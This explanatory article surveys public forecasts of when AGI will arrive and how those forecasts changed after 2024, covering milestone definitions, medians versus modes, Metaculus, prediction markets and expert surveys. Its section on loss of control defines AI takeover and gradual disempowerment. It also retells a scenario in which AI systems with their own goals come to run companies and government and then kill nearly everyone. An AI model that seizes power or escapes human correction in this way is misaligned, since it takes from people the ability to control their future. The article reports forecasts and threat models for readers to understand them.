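# When will AI reach human-level capability, and how likely is loss of control? Public forecasts and their revisions since 2024

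## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, company leaders, professional forecasters and users of prediction websites have tried for decades to forecast when it will arrive. People in the field call these forecasts timelines. Since 2024, forecasters have published many new timelines and revised a good number of them more than once. Most of those who revised theirs in 2025 moved their dates later. In 2026 they moved them earlier, and sharply so in November. Some forecasters also estimate the chance that humans will lose control of AI once it becomes capable enough.

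If one forecaster says 2027 and another says 2047, they may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may be forecasting different events or reporting different statistics. The year a forecaster considers most likely for AGI can be well before the year by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have arrived.

### The milestones

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has asked about AGI in an easier and a harder form. The easier question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, was later called "weakly general AI". It requires one unified system that can hold a conversation well enough to win a particular Turing test prize, score 90% on a test of commonsense language understanding, do SAT mathematics at the 75th percentile of students, and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play.

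The harder question also has four tests, which *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the prediction market Manifold, copies in full. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose it as a machine. Given suitable robotic hardware, it must assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It must average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, finds this definition both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind, so the model car test could delay the date until long after AI can do most remote jobs. But none of the four tests covers long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

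The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a regular survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for the survey as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Strictly, the panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

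High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a more demanding milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI can arrive while employers still have people doing the work. The questionnaire in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) uses HLMI in a weaker sense, for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A forecast date for this weaker version does not indicate when the stronger one will arrive.

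The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has largely given up the term AGI because people define it so differently. It forecasts a ladder of narrower milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC): AI so good at programming that the leading company, if it had to choose, would part with all its software engineers before it gave up coding with AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define the milestone by this choice.
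- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The wording comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): an AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's model needs something more exact, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) supplies it: given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

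An architect's job shows how far apart these milestones are. Architects spend most of the week at a desk, drawing plans, checking them against building codes and negotiating with clients. The rest of the time, they have to be on site to see whether the builder followed the drawings. A hypothetical forecaster might believe that AI software will improve quickly and robots slowly, and that companies will use their best systems in-house for a while before selling them. Those beliefs would lead to a different date for each milestone.

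| Milestone | What AI can then do of the architect's job | Invented forecaster's even-odds year |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Possibly very little: the milestone concerns coding | 2028 |
| SAR | Possibly very little: the milestone concerns AI research | 2029 |
| TED-AI | Nearly all the desk work, better than the best architects | 2030 |
| AGI, LEAP panel | At least 90% of the desk work, in a product on sale at a limited price | 2031 |
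| AGI, Metaculus's harder question | Unclear: no test resembles the job, and the date waits on the model car | 2033 |
| HLMI | Everything, site visits included, for less than an architect costs | 2041 |

A journalist could truthfully quote this forecaster as expecting human-level AI in 2030 or in 2041. Real forecasters also give different dates for different milestones. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo gave even odds of an Automated Coder by 2030 and a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2031. Dates can differ even when the wordings look equivalent. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave even odds of machines outdoing humans at all tasks by 2047, and of machines being able to take over all occupations by 2116.

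Long records of one person's forecasts can have the same problem. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's AGI dates back to 2018, but the November 2020 entry is a forecast of the "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry is about the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The list is still useful, and it quotes the original wording, but some of the change in the dates may come from changes in the question.

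### Probability, median and mode

A careful forecast is a spread of probability over many years, and a single date only summarizes it. The following hypothetical forecast, made at the start of 2025, gives the chances of AGI under one fixed definition.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 12% | 17% |
| 2027 | 23% | 40% |
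| 2028 | 14% | 54% |
| 2029 or later, or never | 46% | |

The modal year, or mode, is the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, here 2027. The median is the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. This forecaster puts the total probability of arrival by the end of 2027 at 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that AGI arrives later or not at all, even though 2027 is the most likely year. Reaching 50% takes ten of the fourteen percentage points assigned to 2028, so the median falls around September 2028 if those points are spread evenly over the year.

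If the 46% in the last row has an average date of 2045 (leaving out "never"), the mean of the whole forecast is about 2035, seven years after the median. Manifold's "expected" year is a mean of this kind, and readers who mistake it for a median will think the traders are more sceptical than they are.

AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive very late, so forecasts have a long tail on one side and the mode tends to come before the median. In August 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His 50% and 90% dates are four decades apart, compared with about two and a half years between his 10% and 50% dates. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier, but the lopsided shape is typical.

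### Why "AI 2027" did not mean a median of 2027

The best-known forecast of recent years suffered from this confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI automates its own development during 2027 and soon far exceeds human abilities. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began in early 2024. By publication in April 2025 it had moved to 2028, though 2027 remained the single most likely year. Scott Alexander, a co-author, disclosed this on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, adding that rewriting the story around another year would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

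Many readers took the title *AI 2027* for a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. When the group published a new model with later dates at the end of 2025, newspapers reported a postponement. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years, comparing 2027, the old most likely year, with the new model's dates in the 2030s. But the article also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when *AI 2027* was published.

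The AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared an old mode with a new figure of a different kind. The new figure came from running the model once with every input at its median, using Lifland's inputs rather than Kokotajlo's. A single run like this need not give the same date as the median of many runs with varied inputs. The newspapers were right that both forecasters had moved later, but they had the wrong starting point. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had gone from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

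### Conditional forecasts and unclear dates

Most published timelines are conditional. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, and their November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. To forecast what will actually happen, a reader must also estimate how likely the condition is to hold and what to expect if it doesn't. For example, if the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown has a 25% chance, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%.

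The LEAP panel's headline date is also conditional. Its median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median arrival year of 2050. Together, those answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%.

Every forecast is also conditional on AGI not having arrived yet. If the invented forecaster reaches January 2027 without AGI, 17 of the original 100 percentage points drop out, leaving 83. The chance of AGI in 2027 rises from 23% to 23/83, or 28%. But the median moves later, to 2029 or beyond, because 2027 and 2028 together hold only 37 of the remaining 83 points. A forecaster can therefore report a later median every year after learning only that AGI hasn't arrived, and this partly explains some of the revisions that make headlines.

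Here "by 2027" means by the end of 2027, which is the same as "before 2028". For the invented forecaster, the chance is 40% by the end of 2027 but only 17% by the first day of that year. Many sources leave this unclear. When the AI Futures Project compiled its history of past medians, it had to treat a bare "2030" as the middle of 2030 because no more precise record existed. A source can also give a date without a probability. The AI company Anthropic predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a chance above 50%, while others leave the intended figure uncertain. Without that figure, nobody can properly score the prediction when the date comes.

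### Terms for the pace of progress

Forecasters who argue from trends rely on a few measures. Scaling means improving models by using more computation and data in training. It drove much of the progress of the past decade, and forecasters disagree about whether it will keep producing gains.

Training computation alone understates progress because developers also find algorithms that get more out of each operation. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company doubles its training computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold.

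The time horizon measures the length of task that an AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled humans on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then checks how often an AI succeeds at tasks of each length. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* says an AI has an R% time horizon of T if its average success rate is R% on tasks that take humans time T. In May 2026, METR put the 80% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is how long the tasks take humans; the AI may finish much sooner. A model's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon, so two horizons are comparable only at the same success rate. Forecasting a date for AGI from the trend in horizons takes further assumptions, above all about how long a horizon AGI requires.

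The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Single benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, so the combined score lets forecasters compare the pace of progress over a longer period. A point on the index has no everyday meaning, so forecasters have to relate it to something that does. In November, Lifland and colleagues looked at how much faster AI research gets with each additional point.

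### What "loss of control" means

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. It could happen through an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes, openly or in secret. It could also happen gradually without a seizure, if governments and companies hand over one decision after another because those that refuse fall behind. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Extinction, the death of every human, is a possible consequence of losing control but not part of its definition, so a forecaster can consistently put loss of control at 30% and extinction at 5%.

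In practice people blur these. In November 2026 Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the replies. One reader asked what "no longer in control" meant concretely, and an OpenAI employee answered that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others use them to mean something much milder. Mowshowitz separates the time until an AI has a given ability from the time until the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome in practice. He also separates both of these from visible takeover and from death.

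In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, loss of control comes well before extinction. As Lifland retells it in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, AI systems with goals of their own emerge in 2027, while a committee of officials and company leaders can still vote to slow down. The committee votes to continue. Over the next years the systems come to run the companies, the government and a fast-growing robot economy, with people perhaps still formally approving decisions. In 2030, once the systems can survive without human help, they kill nearly everyone. A forecast of loss of control in that story would need an earlier date than a forecast of extinction, and the people living through it might not have noticed when they lost control.

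## What do forecasting sites and prediction markets say about AGI by 2027 and by 2029?

A few public websites show AGI forecasts that change from week to week. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and scores them. On prediction markets such as Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. In late summer or autumn 2026, the Metaculus forecast for its harder AGI question implied a chance of about 21% by the end of 2027 and about 42% by the end of 2029. Market prices from the spring and early summer of 2026 ranged from 15% to 26% for the end of 2027 and from 44% to 71% for the end of 2029. These prices vary largely because the contracts pay out on different things.

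### The Metaculus forecast since 2020

AI Impacts, the research group behind the Grace survey, describes Metaculus as an aggregator built on reputation, and users don't bet money there. Users enter predictions, and the site scores them and tracks each user's performance over time. It combines the predictions into a "community prediction" using a model that gives some users more weight than others. For questions about dates, users spread their probability across possible dates, and the site shows the dates by which the community puts the chance at 25%, 50% and 75%.

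The harder question, which requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on exams and programming problems, opened in August 2020. The median forecast was then about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By December 2024 the community gave a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2031. In February 2026 both dates were two years later, at 2029 and 2033. More exact figures from around the same times suggest that "by 2027" and "by 2029" here mean by roughly the start of those years, not the end.

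The table gives the more exact readings. The last two columns are estimates from straight lines drawn between the published dates or, for chances below 25%, between the day of the reading and the 25% date.

| Reading | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About February 2025 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 | 34% | 48% |
| About August 2025 | Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 | 25% | 36% |
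| About late October 2025 | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 18% | 32% |
| About June 2026 | Mar 2029 | Feb 2033 | Jun 2041 | 14% | 30% |
| Late July to late October 2026 | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | 21% | 42% |

Between December 2024 and February 2026, the 25% date moved back two years. If the forecasters had thought AGI equally likely in every future month and had learned only that it hadn't arrived yet, the date would have moved back by exactly fourteen months. It moved ten months more, so the community had become more sceptical, as had most individual forecasters who revised their dates in 2025. By late October 2025, the Metaculus median was June 2033, more than three years later than it had been that February.

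Individual forecasters shifted back toward earlier dates before the Metaculus community did. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, compared published timelines and found that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 had moved earlier. Yet in about June, Metaculus still showed a median of February 2033, and its 25% date had moved even later, to March 2029. By the next reading, at most about five months later, the median had moved more than two years earlier, to 8 November 2030. Many users may seldom update their old entries, which would make the community prediction trail the news.

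Metaculus' easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, followed the same path with earlier dates. Its median was December 2026 around the end of 2024, June 2028 around June 2026, and 3 September 2027 in the latest reading. The latest reading implies a chance of about 54% by the end of 2027 and slightly over 75% by the end of 2029. Metaculus' chance of "AGI by the end of 2027" could therefore be reported as 21% or 54% on the same day, depending on which question is cited.

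A third question on the site asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, and the median answer is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for the harder AGI question. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the AGI question. But it isn't necessarily a mistake for superintelligence to come first, because the model car test could delay the resolution of the harder question.

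### What the market contracts pay out on

On a real-money market, a contract typically pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 26 cents, traders are treating the event as about 26% likely. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

Kalshi's main AGI contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. The rules in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of the contract by the crypto wallet Solflare, include no test of whether the announcement is true. In spring 2026 the price implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. OpenAI might announce AGI early to attract customers and investors, or never use the word at all. Press reports tend to blur the difference between announcing AGI and achieving it. TechBullion gave the January 2026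 price as a 40% chance of OpenAI "achieving AGI by 2030", and put Polymarket's chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%. The Information reported more carefully in late 2025 that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of *announcing* AGI during 2026.

A second Kalshi contract pays if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. Under the rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a claim of an "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" system does not count, but a press release from a small start-up claiming AGI itself might be enough. In June 2026 this contract implied a 71% chance of such an announcement before 2030. The Metaculus forecast for its harder question implied about 30% by the same date. Most of that gap is probably because announcing AGI is much easier than building a system that passes four tests.

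Manifold users bet with mana, a play currency they can buy with real money and donate to charity but cannot cash out. In a yearly series of markets, they bet on whether AGI will exist and be publicly announced before a given date, with AGI loosely described as AI that can learn and reason across a wide range of problems much as a human can. *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 15% in May 2026, and *Will we get AGI before 2029?* stood at 29% in April.

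| Contract | Pays out if | Price from | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces AGI | Spring 2026 | 26% | n/a | 44% |
| Kalshi, any company | Any company announces AGI in explicit words | June 2026 | n/a | 64% | 71% |
| Manifold | Loosely defined AGI exists and is announced | April–May 2026 | 15% | 29% | n/a |
| Manifold, before a rule change | Same description of AGI | April 2025 | 25% | n/a | 61% |

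The two Manifold rows are not quite comparable. In April 2025, Manifold's market on AGI before 2028 stood at 25%, and its *Will we get AGI before 2030?* market stood at 61%. In November 2025, a moderator tied the whole series to another market. If AGI hasn't arrived by a given year according to that market, the yearly market for that year resolves to "no". If it has arrived, the moderators will still look into the details. The fall from 25% to 15% for 2028 therefore reflects both a change in traders' beliefs and a change in the rules.

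The main market in the series is now Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, whose description calls its definition of AGI "a work in progress". Its creator wants the definition to capture truly human-level intelligence, mental but not physical, and to avoid paying out on a technicality. At one point the market's mean forecast was 2035. The Information reported that Manifold's traders saw even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036, but it may have misread a mean of this kind as a median.

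### How much trading stands behind the prices

Prediction markets have grown very large, but little of the money goes to questions about AGI. The Block's *Bernstein sees annual prediction market volumes hitting $10 trillion by 2035* (2026) reports an estimate of about $300 billion in trading across the industry from January to August 2026. On Polymarket, sports made up 52% of volume, politics 22% and crypto 21%, leaving about 5% for everything else, including all AI contracts. Within AI, traders seem to like bets that pay off soon. The Information found that wagers on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in late 2025.

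Manifold's markets are far smaller. By May 2026, 305 people had traded on whether AGI would arrive before 2028, with a total volume of 150,000 mana. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana, so that volume equaled the sign-up grants of 150 users. The anchor market had 40 traders when it showed the 2035 figure. With so few traders, one confident person can move a price several points, and there may be nobody who cares enough to move it back.

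Kalshi's any-company contract may show the effects of thin trading. In June 2026 it implied a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. If no company has made the announcement by the start of 2029, these prices imply a 19% chance of one during that year (7 of the remaining 36 points). The equivalent figure for 2030 is only 7% (2 of the remaining 29). There is no obvious reason for an announcement to become so much less likely as the systems improve, so it is more likely that no trader has found it worthwhile to correct the mismatch.

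Heavy trading would not guarantee accuracy either. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* lists three large misses from 2026, including a candidate for governor of Wisconsin who lost a primary after traders had put the chance of winning at 95%. Three misses picked out afterward are weak evidence of overall accuracy, since events priced at 80% should fail to happen one time in five. But all three were elections, which, unlike AGI, have fixed dates and official counts.

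### Why the numbers can mislead

A forecast of when a question will resolve depends on the requirement that is hardest to meet. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because Metaculus's easier question includes the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and requires one unified system to pass every test. The trader could have made that bet while expecting very capable AI in 2025. Metaculus's harder question may instead be too easy to satisfy. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that it will resolve on a system that isn't really AGI, though there were only seven of them. Scott Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that people keep gaming the resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus.

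The participants also change, and they aren't a random sample. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus's AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI, which may make them better informed or more inclined to expect AGI soon. The harder Metaculus question had 1,499 forecasters around February 2025 and 1,741 by about August. Over that period, the median date moved later by more than two years, and some of that shift may have come from the 242 newcomers. The jump back in 2026 is harder to explain this way, because the total stayed at about 1,900. Existing users must have changed their minds, unless the site's weighting shifted a lot.

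Long-dated contracts tie up money for years, so mistakes in the price can persist. When Kalshi's traders put an OpenAI announcement before 2030 at 44%, a bet against it cost about 56 cents. Suppose a trader was sure the real chance was 35%. The bet was then worth 65 cents on average, a gain of 16%, but the trader might have to wait until the end of 2029 to collect, which reduces the return to about 4% a year. If a savings account pays as much, the trader has no reason to take the risk, and the price stays nine points too high. Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes.

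Traders who expect AGI to cause an upheaval may also stay away because they doubt that the exchange will still be paying out, or that a dollar will be worth much to them by then. If so, they won't buy even when the price looks low to them, and the market price will understate the chance of AGI. The effect should be weaker for contracts that pay on an announcement, which could come well before any upheaval. But employees of the company may know about the announcement in advance, and The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop staff from betting with confidential information. Such bets can make a price more accurate in the last days before an announcement, but they also discourage outsiders from trading.

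Metaculus avoids most of the problems that money causes, but its users wait just as long for their rewards. A careful forecast about the 2030s made today may not be scored for a decade. The site's good record comes mainly from near-term political and economic events, and nobody knows how well its users' skill carries over to an unprecedented event.

### What the numbers are good for

The Metaculus series is most useful as a record of how forecasts change. The question has been open since 2020, so a shift in its dates is less likely to reflect a new definition than a shift in one person's public statements would be. It also includes people who never publish their own timelines, so it depends less on whom one quotes. The mid-2026 shift to much earlier dates is therefore good evidence that a broad group of interested people had changed their minds, even if the exact date of November 2030 deserves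 little trust.

The probabilities themselves are a rougher guide. In mid-2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was at most 26% on Metaculus's harder question and on the market contracts with a price for that date, and none was near zero. These figures predate METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how the report led several prominent forecasters to move their dates sharply earlier. If Metaculus's users also moved their forecasts earlier, the 21% for the end of 2027 is lower than what they now believe.

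## Why do surveys of experts give later dates?

Large surveys of experts put even odds of human-level AI in the 2040s or later, at least a decade after the Metaculus forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on computing power, but 2047 from the most recent large survey then available. Some of the gap comes from how the surveys define the milestone and word the question. Much of the rest probably reflects disagreement about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research.

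### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the team invited everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes the method in *FAQ*. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on risk would have little effect on whether they took part. The team also paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 15% took part, giving 2,778 responses.

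A random subset of 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 10% chance in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A straight line between those two points gives about 14% by 2029.

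The average may differ from what a typical researcher believes. If one researcher in ten were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the other nine gave it no chance, the average would be 10%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls, so the headline date depends partly on the analysts' choices.

### Two questions that should have had similar answers

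Another random subset, 774 people, estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Their average forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for HLMI.

The two dates are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, or only slightly later if combining the tasks is difficult. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups of respondents should have held similar views on average.

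Grace and colleagues think a framing effect may explain the gap, but they don't know. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked, when its substance stays the same. They note that people who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job may have led them to give a later date. The HLMI group wasn't asked about specific jobs first. Only that group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

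*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers the simpler explanation that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's wording rules this out, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

A second framing effect appeared within the HLMI question itself. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, by around 2040, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years, by around 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The format should make no difference, but it moved the date by 17 years, more than the gap between 2047 and the Metaculus median at the end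 of 2024.

These effects make the absolute dates unreliable, but they matter less for changes over time, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical.

### What changed in the 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and released it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analyzed 1,580 after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

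| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, even odds | All occupations automatable, even odds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates moved earlier again, HLMI by five years and full automation by eighteen. In 2016 researchers expected HLMI in 45 years, and by the end of 2024 they expected it in 18. Most of that change came after 2022. The gap between the two dates has narrowed but is still more than 50 years.

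AI Impacts released these results about 21 months after the December 2024 survey, so they reflect none of the progress of 2025 and 2026. This delay explains at most part of the gap with other forecasts. In the same month as the survey, the Metaculus community gave even odds of AGI by 2031, eleven years before the researchers' date for HLMI.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs the LEAP panel, held an earlier exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of subject experts and superforecasters, people selected for unusual accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

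The tournament's organizers asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for a book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed, rather than writing a technical test for it. The median superforecaster gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so these numbers are mainly useful as a baseline for measuring how far superforecasters have moved since.

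### The LEAP panel

LEAP surveys many of the same people repeatedly, while the AI Impacts surveys recruit a new sample each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered that wave came from varied fields and included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The wave also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

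The panel gave its AGI dates in wave 8, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying each conditional figure by 80% gives the overall chances:

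| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Based on these figures, the experts' overall forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. The panel's probability of AGI by the end of 2029 must be below 20%, but the published figures don't show how far below.

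The multiplication is only approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 80%, 95% and 50%. If it does arrive before 2100, they put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 20%, 50% and 90%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 16%, 47.5% and 45%, with a median of 45%.

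For superforecasters, the same calculation gives about a 40% probability by 2047. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave about half that probability by 2050. The groups and definitions differ, but the change is large enough to suggest a real shift toward earlier dates.

Forecasting Research Institute researchers measured more recent changes by repeating a question they first asked in summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

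The institute has published two later survey waves, and the second closed on July 7, 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers possible harms, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits. Neither gives a new AGI date, so the institute's latest figure is still 2050, which dates from before individual forecasters sharply revised their forecasts in November.

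### The dispute over LEAP's "rapid progress" figure

One of the panel's best-known results appeared to show that experts expected much earlier dates. *Introducing LEAP*, the November 2025 launch announcement, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, shortens years of research to days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. The average expert gave a 28% chance to the slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant.

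A reader objected that the institute had misreported the answers. The question had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of progress. A forecaster who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and most will choose "moderate" would answer 23% for "rapid", despite seeing almost no chance that a majority will choose it. Another forecaster, who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist chooses "rapid" and otherwise expects none to choose it, would also answer 23%. It's therefore impossible to tell from the answers which of these beliefs the experts held. The institute corrected its description.

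The correction matters when comparing timelines. If the old figure were a probability, it would mean a 23% chance by 2030 of AI at least roughly as capable as LEAP's definition of AGI requires. Wave 8 implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. That would mean the experts became much more sceptical during a period when they raised their estimates of AI's impact. Wave 8's AGI question also relies on the panel's future opinion, but it avoids the ambiguity because the experts estimate the probability that a majority will agree.

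### Do stricter definitions explain the gap?

Definitions explain some of the difference in dates. HLMI includes plumbing, surgery and every other physical task, which Zvi Mowshowitz calls "a very high bar" in *AI Impacts Survey*. LEAP leaves out physical work, but its standard applies to every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could transform most offices and still not meet that standard because of a few occupations it couldn't do. The panel's answers are consistent with this possibility. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 on Silver's scale by 2040, well above the 20% or so implied for AGI by 2039. Some of them apparently expect AI to rival agriculture in importance before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

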